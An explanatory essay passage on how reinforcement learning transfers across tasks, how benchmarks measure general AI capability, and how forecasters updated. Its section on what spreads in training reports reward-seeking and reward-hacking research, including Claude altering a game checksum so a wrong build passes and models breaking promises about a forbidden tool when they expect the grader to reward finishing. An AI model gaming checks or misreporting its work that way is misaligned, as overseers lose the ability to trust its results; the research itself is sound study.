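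Success may not carry over to larger programs. The strong models read widely and rarely went back to a function, whereas people returned to the same functions repeatedly. A model that works this way has to fit everything it has read into its context window. In a collection of 4,000 real binaries, the full decompiled text exceeded a million-token window in 2% to 39% of cases, depending on the type of program.

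### Measuring transfer from training

A model that is good at both decompiling and explaining programs may have learned the two skills from different parts of its training. Researchers test whether practice at one task improves another by training a model on the first task only and comparing its scores on the second before and after.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with mathematics. They trained two copies of the model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated worked solutions from a larger model. The table gives average scores before and after training.

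| Benchmarks | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28% | 50% | 54% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning) | 30% | 45% | 51% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 46% | 21% | 53% |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both improved the model's mathematics and other reasoning. But the copy trained by imitation became much worse at tasks such as following simple instructions, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning improved slightly. The same difference appeared in a comparison of more than 20 published models, although those models also differ in many other ways.

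To express transfer as a single number, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. For each benchmark they calculate the relative gain:

(score after − score before) / score before

They average this over the benchmarks in a group and divide the result by the average for mathematics. An index of 100% would mean that the group had the same relative gain as mathematics, and a negative index means that performance on the group got worse.

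For the tasks that need little reasoning, the index after reinforcement learning is 29%, which is the ratio of the average relative gains on these tasks (52%) and in mathematics (176%). But nearly all of the 52% comes from CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, where the score rose from 10% to 28%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5%. A score of 10% is very low for a model of this size, and it may mean that the untrained model often failed to answer in the required form, in which case some of the measured transfer is just better formatting.

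*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) avoids most of this problem in one of its tests. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to find machine-checkable counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that the untrained model already answered in the right format. Its score rose from 83% to 88% after reinforcement learning, while imitation alone left it at 82%. The gain is much smaller than most of those in the table above, but more convincing.

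### New abilities, or old ones more often?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can only reinforce answers that the model produces during training, so it may teach a model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries.

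Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving A on one try | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving B on one try | 2% | 0% |
| Average score with one try | 6% | 45% |
| Average score with 256 tries | over 99% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better when each model gets one try. With 256 tries, the untrained model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model can still solve only A.

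Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models solved more problems when given a few tries, but the untrained versions overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, one untrained model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the untrained model's reasoning for the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

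They conclude that this kind of training had not produced new ways of reasoning, though they suggest that longer training or training with many steps of interaction might. In *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the trained models stayed ahead of the untrained one for up to 32 tries on problems from a difficult mathematics contest, which seems to conflict with that conclusion. But in the earlier study, untrained models often overtook trained ones only after more than 32 tries, so this result doesn't settle the question.

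Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the training matters for work without a checker, where a model has to be right on the first try.

### From checked tasks to open-ended ones

Yin and colleagues also compared training with and without a checker. They trained copies of the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 requests each and kept nearly everything else the same. One copy solved mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another answered ordinary chat requests and got its reward from a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

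| Test | Before | Mathematics with a checker | Chat with a preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 72% | 80% | 79% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59% | 83% | 82% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 27% | 64% | 79% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4% | 30% | 61% |

Training with checked answers carried over well to programming and partly to open-ended requests. On both open-ended tests, which another language model judges, the model trained on mathematics improved a lot but stayed well behind the one trained on chat. Training on multi-subject questions with checked answers instead of mathematics made little difference. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) also reports that training on mathematics alone generalises poorly to open-ended requests.

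More surprisingly, the copy in the chat column, which never received a reward for matching a known answer, improved at mathematics and programming almost as much as the copy trained with a checker. A checker therefore wasn't necessary for most of the gain. Both kinds of training reduced reasoning errors on MATH500 from 27% of answers to about 20%, so neater formatting doesn't explain the improvement. The untrained model may already have had much of the ability, and both kinds of training may have brought it out, which would fit the findings of Yue and colleagues.

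Whether training carries over also depends on which field the model is trained on and which it is tested on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each combination of training field and test field, covering mathematics, code, database queries and general questions. Of the 12 combinations with different fields, nine improved on the untrained model. Training on mathematics helped in every field, but training on database queries made the model worse at mathematics.

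Training on code may also carry over less well than training on mathematics. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics made them better at picking code, but training on code helped only a little with mathematics. The paper suggests that tests of code are a less reliable source of rewards than checks of mathematical answers. None of these studies trained models on decompilation, so its effect on other abilities is still unknown.

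### Transfer between programming tasks

Training on one kind of programming task can improve others considerably. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model, on 1,700 tasks. The model's reward was the share of hidden checks it passed. On tasks that required changing an existing project, the reward fell to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

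After training, the model did better on all six outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 60% to 65% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 67% to 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-Marathon, which requires complete systems and allows up to ten hours for some tasks, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one, although the training had included no tasks that long. The model also needed fewer steps on the benchmarks where the team measured them.

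Mehta and colleagues read pairs of the model's attempts, one from before training and one from after. On tasks it solved only after training, the model now tended to implement the whole specification, base its tests on the requirements instead of its own code, and keep track of what must not break. They conclude that the model learned a better way of finishing work rather than new facts.

These habits could address some of the maintainers' complaints in METR's studies. But automatic checks graded all six benchmarks, so the results don't show whether a maintainer would accept more of the code. The researchers read only tasks on which the trained model had improved, and most of the scores come from a single run. All three researchers work at Surge AI, the company whose tasks they used.

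Mehta and colleagues also describe earlier work from their group in which the training and test tasks differed more. Training a model on office tasks that included no software engineering raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

### What else spreads in training

Checked rewards can also teach a model to pursue whatever it thinks the checker will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. A model is reward-seeking without reward-hacking if, for example, it considers cheating on a test but does the job properly because it thinks the grader would notice. When Claude changed the checksum of Snowboard Kids 2 so that a wrong version would pass, it did something like reward-hacking, but we can't tell from the change alone whether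 it was thinking about a grader.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure the tendency. They give two copies of a model further training on invented articles and papers, which present opposite claims as fact. For example:

- One copy learns that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that its developer prefers ordinary loops.
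- The other copy learns that its grader likes loops and that its developer prefers list comprehensions.

Both copies then write programs. The "grader gap" is the percentage of programs that use comprehensions for the copy whose grader likes them, minus the percentage for the other copy. If these were 70% and 40%, the gap would be 30 points. A model that sided with its developer would have a negative gap.

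Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, but the gap between two parties other than the grader, such as users and developers, stayed small. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, not just more obedient.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behaviour changed much less.

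The measure also gave sensible results on models whose behavior was already known. The gap was 86 points for a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat, compared with 33 points for the ordinary version.

It is unclear how general the finding is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with OLMo 3, which has public versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. It was one person's course project, but it suggests that not every model trained with a checker becomes a reward-seeker.

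How varied the training is may explain part of the difference. A habit such as skipping a difficult test earns reward only in tasks with that kind of test, whereas working out what the grader will reward can help in almost any task. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely. If this is right, the varied training that should be best for general ability may also encourage reward-seeking. Most arguments about how traits spread in training are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

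Training can make a trait more common even if the trait isn't rewarded. Suppose a decompiler's better attempts tend to have confident comments, and the checker ignores comments. Rewarding the better attempts will still make confident comments more frequent, including on functions that the model gets wrong. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this in a simulation where the reward depends only on an answer's quality and the trait is correlated with quality.

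Scores may not reveal side effects of training. In the experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learned shortcuts such as overstating their confidence in an answer. In some cases, their normal scores stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

### Is hard-to-check work improving too?

If training with checkers were the only cause of progress, work that is hard to check should be falling behind. METR's study with maintainers gives slight evidence that it is. After adjustment, merge rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. It shrank to about four points, with a very large margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

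The reasons for rejection are more encouraging. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely changed, but many more of the failures were due only to poor code quality rather than to failed tests. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, so passing tests does not guarantee good code.

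A strict yes-or-no judgement can also hide progress. None of the 15 attempts in METR's first study was ready to merge. A somewhat better model might also have scored zero but left much less to fix. Measuring how long a person needs to finish the work would show such an improvement earlier.

The study by Doria and colleagues offers some evidence from work in which the model can't check its own answers. On the two programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, scored 2.2 and 3.2 out of seven, while the best models of 2026 scored at least 6.0 on both. But companies may have trained the newer models on similar puzzles with checked answers, so this improvement could itself come from training with checkers.

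METR's 2025 comparison of time horizons across fields found rapid growth in most of them, even in some where the horizons were still very short, which suggests that progress is not limited to software. But the comparison required a definite score for every attempt, so it provides little evidence about work that is hard to score. METR's ratings of how messy tasks are seem more relevant to such work, and agents improved at similar rates on the messier and the cleaner tasks.

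Developers are also finding ways to reward work that has no ordinary checker. One way is to write a rubric, a list of specific criteria, and have a language model judge each answer by it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this approach, covers its use in training for creative writing, long reports and open-ended questions. Another way, described in *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026), is to turn an open-ended task into a kind of game with a hidden fact that a program can check. The paper reports gains in summarising and creative writing.

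Yin and colleagues' experiments with a preference model show that even an imperfect judge can produce large gains. But such a judge can also reward answers that only look good, which gives a reward-seeking model an incentive to write them.

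## What one kind of success says about general capability

Models have improved at many kinds of work at once, including some that nobody can check automatically, so someone who sees a model succeed at decompilation may expect it to do well at other tasks. Whether that is reasonable depends on what general capability means and how often a system without it would succeed at decompilation.

### Three definitions of general capability

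By the simplest definition, a model is generally capable if it has a high average score across many unlike tasks. The average depends heavily on which tasks are included, and it can hide large differences between a model's scores. A model that scores 95% on decompilation and 35% on each of three other tests averages 50%, the same as a model that scores 50% on all four. Decompilation also has little effect on an average of many tasks. If it is one of 40 equally weighted tasks, raising a model's decompilation score from 20% to 100% raises the average by only two points.

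Some researchers also require breadth for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that artificial general intelligence must match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A model with one outstanding score and several poor ones would not meet this standard.

Another definition comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single underlying factor explained this. For AI, general capability would then be whatever makes models' scores on different tests rise and fall together. Researchers can find such a factor only by comparing many models.

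François Chollet proposed a third definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. A high test score measures only skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. Suppose one model decompiles 80% of programs for a new processor after training on a million examples, and another decompiles 70% after reading the processor's manual. The second model is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though it decompiles fewer programs.

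| Definition | What success at decompilation adds | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many tasks | very little, as one task among many | someone has to choose the tasks |
| Common factor behind test scores | more, if decompilation scores correlate with other scores | the result depends on which models and tests one compares |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | little, unless one knows how much practice the model had | companies rarely publish their training data |

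A model can do well by one definition of general capability and badly by another. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeats an argument he has made for a year and a half, that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at real work as a result. A model with this weakness could still have an excellent average score.

People who treat success at decompilation as a sign of general capability usually seem to mean ability across many different tasks, including ones the model was not prepared for. This definition combines the breadth of an average score across tasks with Chollet's emphasis on novelty.

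### From a score to a claim

Psychologists often measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality traits. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply this idea to language models by dividing each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

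In a typical decompilation benchmark, a model tries to recover C code from the binaries of short functions and is scored on re-executability. It is less clear whether the score measures skill at decompiling short functions, understanding of programs, or general capability. The same score is weaker evidence for each broader interpretation.

Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that a test is valid:

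- Content validity means that the test covers all the important parts of the phenomenon. Short exercises with simple types leave out much of what real programs contain.
- Ecological validity means that the test resembles the setting people care about. An analyst with an unknown binary rarely has a set of tests to run.
- Convergent validity means that scores agree with other tests of the same thing.
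- Discriminant validity means that scores agree less with tests of different things.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) illustrates the last two with mathematics. If a mathematics benchmark correlated no better with other mathematics benchmarks than with geography trivia, it would be hard to argue that it measured mathematical ability in particular. Someone who wants to use decompilation as a test of general capability needs almost the opposite result, which is that its scores correlate with scores on tests unrelated to programs.

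Most benchmark designers don't examine these questions closely. Bean and colleagues used a team of 29 expert reviewers to assess 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so current practice may be better or worse.

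The choice of test items can also make a benchmark easier than it looks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that contest doesn't predict how it will handle large numbers. Decompilation benchmarks have a similar bias, because a function usually has to compile and run on its own before anyone can test it.

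A benchmark can still be a good test of a narrow skill. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, despite probable contamination, and object mainly when people treat the results as evidence of "logical reasoning". Similarly, most decompilation benchmarks can be good tests of decompilation, but their results are weaker evidence of general capability.

### One factor in a formula

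The common-factor definition is the only one of the three that gives a direct way to estimate general capability from a single test. Factor analysis separates what scores on different tests have in common from what is specific to each test, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains. With one factor, the formula is

x = L × f + e

Here x is a model's score on a test, and f is the model's level on the general factor. L is the test's loading, which measures how strongly scores depend on that factor. The term e covers everything else that affects the score, including special skill at this kind of task, familiarity with the questions, and luck. Both x and f are measured in standard deviations from the average model, so an x of 2 is a very high score.

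Researchers can't observe f or L directly, so they estimate them from the correlations between tests. If the e terms of different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. For example, if decompilation had a loading of 0.9 and a chemistry test had a loading of 0.8, their correlation would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If a model scores 2 on decompilation, the best estimate of its general factor is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and its expected chemistry score is 0.72 × 2 = 1.44. If decompilation's loading were only 0.5, the same score would give estimates of 1.0 for the general factor and 0.8 for chemistry. A high decompilation score is therefore good evidence of general capability only if decompilation has a high loading. The analyses below don't report a loading for decompilation, so the best available guide is how other tests behave.

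### What the analyses find

Ilić and Gignac carried out an early study of this kind in 2024, with 591 models. According to Kearns, one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73. In people, a single factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in mental test scores. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they measured "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve new kinds of problems.

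Later analyses have also found a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In Krakauer's study, it accounted for 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks.

The best-known measure based on this idea is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score of a model at any index level. The index gives less weight to benchmarks on which nearly every model scores close to 0% or 100%, because they do little to separate models.

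Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In theory, a gain of ten points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this kind of reading, arguing that the size of each step comes from the assumptions in the statistical model. IQ scores have the same problem, since the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 need not be equal gains in ability. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how far apart they are.

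The correlations behind the index are the strongest statistical reason to infer general capability from one test. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a test in another category almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

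### How much of the factor is just progress?

These correlations come partly from comparing old models with new ones. Shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged two to sixteen because both increase with age, but the correlation would be much weaker among ten-year-olds alone. Similarly, a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

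Krakauer tried to remove the effect of progress over time by subtracting the score expected for each model's release date. The share of variation due to the general factor fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The general factor therefore reflects more than progress over time, at least among these 19 models.

Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors together explained. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and Kearns concludes that it mostly reflects size and should not be modelled as a general ability.

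The data don't fully support that conclusion. Size predicted less than half of the variation in the dominant factor, and adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to a still substantial 0.48. The dominant factor does split into two large ones in the preferred analysis, which includes size and rescales the scores. But much the same split appeared when Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, so the rescaling seems to be responsible. A factor that follows size can still be a general ability, because larger models may really be better at almost everything.

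### Signs of specialisation

Different companies' models have somewhat different strengths and weaknesses, so a single factor can't fully explain their performance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the general factor captures about half the variation in a large set of recent benchmarks. The next largest component combines strength in agentic tasks with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models have the five highest scores on this component, but it is only borderline statistically significant.

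Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) calculated separate indexes for the two fields and found a similar pattern. Most generations of Claude did better on software and worse on mathematics than their general index would predict. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both came within one point of their general index.

Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised over time. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. But the last group contains only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

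Krakauer also subtracts the general factor and finds that the remaining scores are mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. The paper treats this as evidence of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. Subtraction alone would produce roughly this result, because the five sets of remaining scores must add up to about zero. If they vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be close to −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. The remaining score for writing short programs correlates positively with the one for school arithmetic and negatively with the one for difficult science questions.

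Models built for one task fit the pattern least well. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. A small model trained only to decompile is one example, and a correlation found among general-purpose models can't be used to judge it.

### When a test becomes a training target

People with large vocabularies tend to be good readers, because they picked up many of their words by reading. A vocabulary test can therefore predict reading ability, but not for someone who memorised the word list for the test.

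The same can happen with decompilation. With the loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 from the earlier example, a model whose general factor is 0.5 should score about 0.45 on decompilation and 0.4 on chemistry without special training. If its developer then trains it intensively on decompilation, adding 1.5 to e and leaving f unchanged, its decompilation score rises to 1.95. Someone who applies the old formula will estimate the general factor at about 1.8 and expect a chemistry score of 1.4, but the model will still score about 0.4.

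Special training can also have broader effects. If the same training had raised the general factor from 0.5 to 1.5, and e by only 0.6, the decompilation score would still be 1.95, but the model would score about 1.2 on chemistry. The decompilation score alone can't distinguish these cases. Researchers can distinguish them by testing models on other tasks before and after training, and such studies have found both wide and narrow gains.

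The correlation across all models may hold even when developers train for decompilation. If they all trained equally hard on it, all the scores would rise by about the same amount and the ranking would barely change. The correlation breaks down when only some developers train for it.

A developer can also target a benchmark without training on its questions. Bean and colleagues point out that when many teams try to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the methods that happen to suit it. After years of this, the methods can fit the benchmark better than they fit the ability it was meant to measure.

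Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

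The author takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. The spending isn't conclusive, because training on specialised data could also improve other abilities. Progress could be broad and fast in either world, but in the contingent one it would depend on continued investment, and a task that nobody had paid for could lag far behind.

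Decompilation would help tell the two worlds apart if developers had neglected it, because a model that did well without training on it would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders can't tell how much decompilation training the leading models have had, and developers can easily train models on it because examples are easy to produce and tools for checking the answers already exist.

### The argument premise by premise

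The case for treating success at decompilation as weak evidence of general capability runs as follows:

1. A reliable checker raises success rates, because a model can retry and keep only what passes.
2. Decompilation is constrained, so the model has few choices to make.
3. The model may remember similar code from its training data.
4. A system without general capability would therefore probably succeed too.
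5. So success is weak evidence of general capability.

The claim about checkers is well supported, but a checker can only accept or reject what the model proposes. In GambiConf's tests on old games, traditional tools matched very few functions even with a perfect checker.

The claim about constraints fits single functions better than whole programs. It also depends on the assumption that having few choices makes a task easy, but a problem with exactly one right answer can be extremely hard. Constraints probably help mainly because the model doesn't have to decide what to build.

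Recall is a real possibility on public benchmarks, but a much less likely explanation for the matching of games with unpublished source code.

The step from these three premises to the fourth is the weakest part of the argument. The premises show that a checker, constraints and familiar code make decompilation easier, but not that they make it easy enough for a system without general capability. Similarly, allowing books in a quantum physics exam makes it easier, but most people would still fail.

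The fourth claim needs its own evidence, and some exists for short functions. With feedback, the small specialised model AutoDecompiler passed the tests for nearly all the HumanEval exercises, yet few people would call it generally capable. A model can therefore score highly on short, public functions without being generally capable.

The documented successes at matching a whole game with language models, however, all relied on strong general-purpose models. This suggests that general ability helps, but it doesn't prove that general ability is necessary, because a small model trained as intensively for matching as AutoDecompiler was for short functions might also do well.

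The conclusion also depends on how general capability is defined. If it means efficient learning, even a completely rebuilt game is weak evidence unless we know how much the model practiced. If it means the common factor, success could be fairly strong evidence, provided the developer did not target decompilation.

### Working it out in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a success should change someone's mind. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model has general capability. They believe that a model with it would succeed at a certain decompilation task 90% of the time, and a model without it 60% of the time. These figures are invented for illustration. For 1,000 such models, they would expect:

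| | With general capability | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | 180 | 480 | 660 |
| Fail | 20 | 320 | 340 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 660 models that succeed, 180 have general capability, so one success should raise the person's belief from 20% to about 27%. Of the 340 that fail, only 20 have it, so a failure should lower the belief to about 6%.

In this case a failure is stronger evidence than a success, because most models would succeed even without general capability. Success is 1.5 times as likely with general capability as without it (90% against 60%), while failure is four times as likely without it as with it (40% against 10%).

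The result changes a great deal if models without general capability rarely succeed:

| Chance of success without general capability | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 10% | 69% | 3% |

If a model without general capability has a 90% chance of success, the same as a model with it, success is no evidence of general capability. If its chance is only 10%, one success raises the probability that the model has general capability from 20% to 69%. Most of the disagreement about decompilation is about how likely a model without general capability is to succeed, which differs from task to task. That chance may well be above 60% for a short public function with tests, but it should be much lower for a large unpublished program that a model explains correctly without a checker.

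A failure is good evidence against general capability only if a capable model would nearly always succeed. Technical problems can prevent that, such as the trouble Gemma 4 had fetching code through IDA Pro. If a capable model succeeded only 70% of the time, a failure would lower the probability that the model is capable to 16% instead of 6%.

Weak evidence can also add up. Suppose the probability that a model has general capability starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the model then succeeds at five unrelated tasks. If each success is 1.5 times as likely with general capability as without it, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the probability rises to about 65%. This calculation holds only if the successes are independent. Five functions from the same benchmark share a checker, a programming language and perhaps a source in the training data, so decompiling all five may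 provide little more evidence than decompiling one.

### Why some forecasters changed their minds

In an essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. One reason was that models could now complete very large software tasks that are easy to check.

He doesn't argue that such tasks prove general capability. Several of his reasons concern the pace of progress. The tasks seem intuitively difficult, he hadn't expected models to manage them so soon, and time horizons on them seem to be growing faster than exponentially.

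His remaining reasons are practical. Models that are very good at checkable software tasks could speed up AI research even if mediocre at everything else, for instance by building research tools or writing faster versions of experiments. He also found that better instructions and supporting software improved results on large tasks, so earlier tests may have understated what models could do.

In Redwood Research's essay, Greenblatt also gives evidence on the other side. He thinks that models have poor "taste" and "judgment", the instincts needed when the right choice isn't obvious, and that these are improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. He suspects that taste doesn't carry over well from one field to another. When he tried to automate small safety research projects, poor taste was the biggest obstacle. His probability rose from 15% to just under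 30%, which multiplies the odds by a little over two, so even all his evidence together amounts to a moderate update.

Patel's view changed more. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he gives the speed of progress in mathematics as an important reason. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, but in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

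Patel discusses an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He adds that AI research needs them less than mathematics does, because mathematicians mainly want understanding, while AI companies mainly want methods that work, which persistent trial and error can find.

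The reply is persuasive for methods that researchers can test cheaply, but less so for those that need a very large training run, because a model gets few attempts at them. Greenblatt thinks most current research at AI companies needs either expensive tests or a fair amount of taste. Still, he believes very fast engineers with only modest taste could speed up that research considerably.

Patel cites some direct evidence that research has already sped up. After three months inside Anthropic, METR found that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Full automation is a much higher standard, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives early evidence from a test called InnovationEval that AI has not reached it.

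In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an extremely rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration within three years at 10–20%. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil doubts that AI systems could fit ten years of progress into about six months by continually finding more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of computing power. He questions how far one improvement will lead to the next, but he still has high expectations for particular tasks. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
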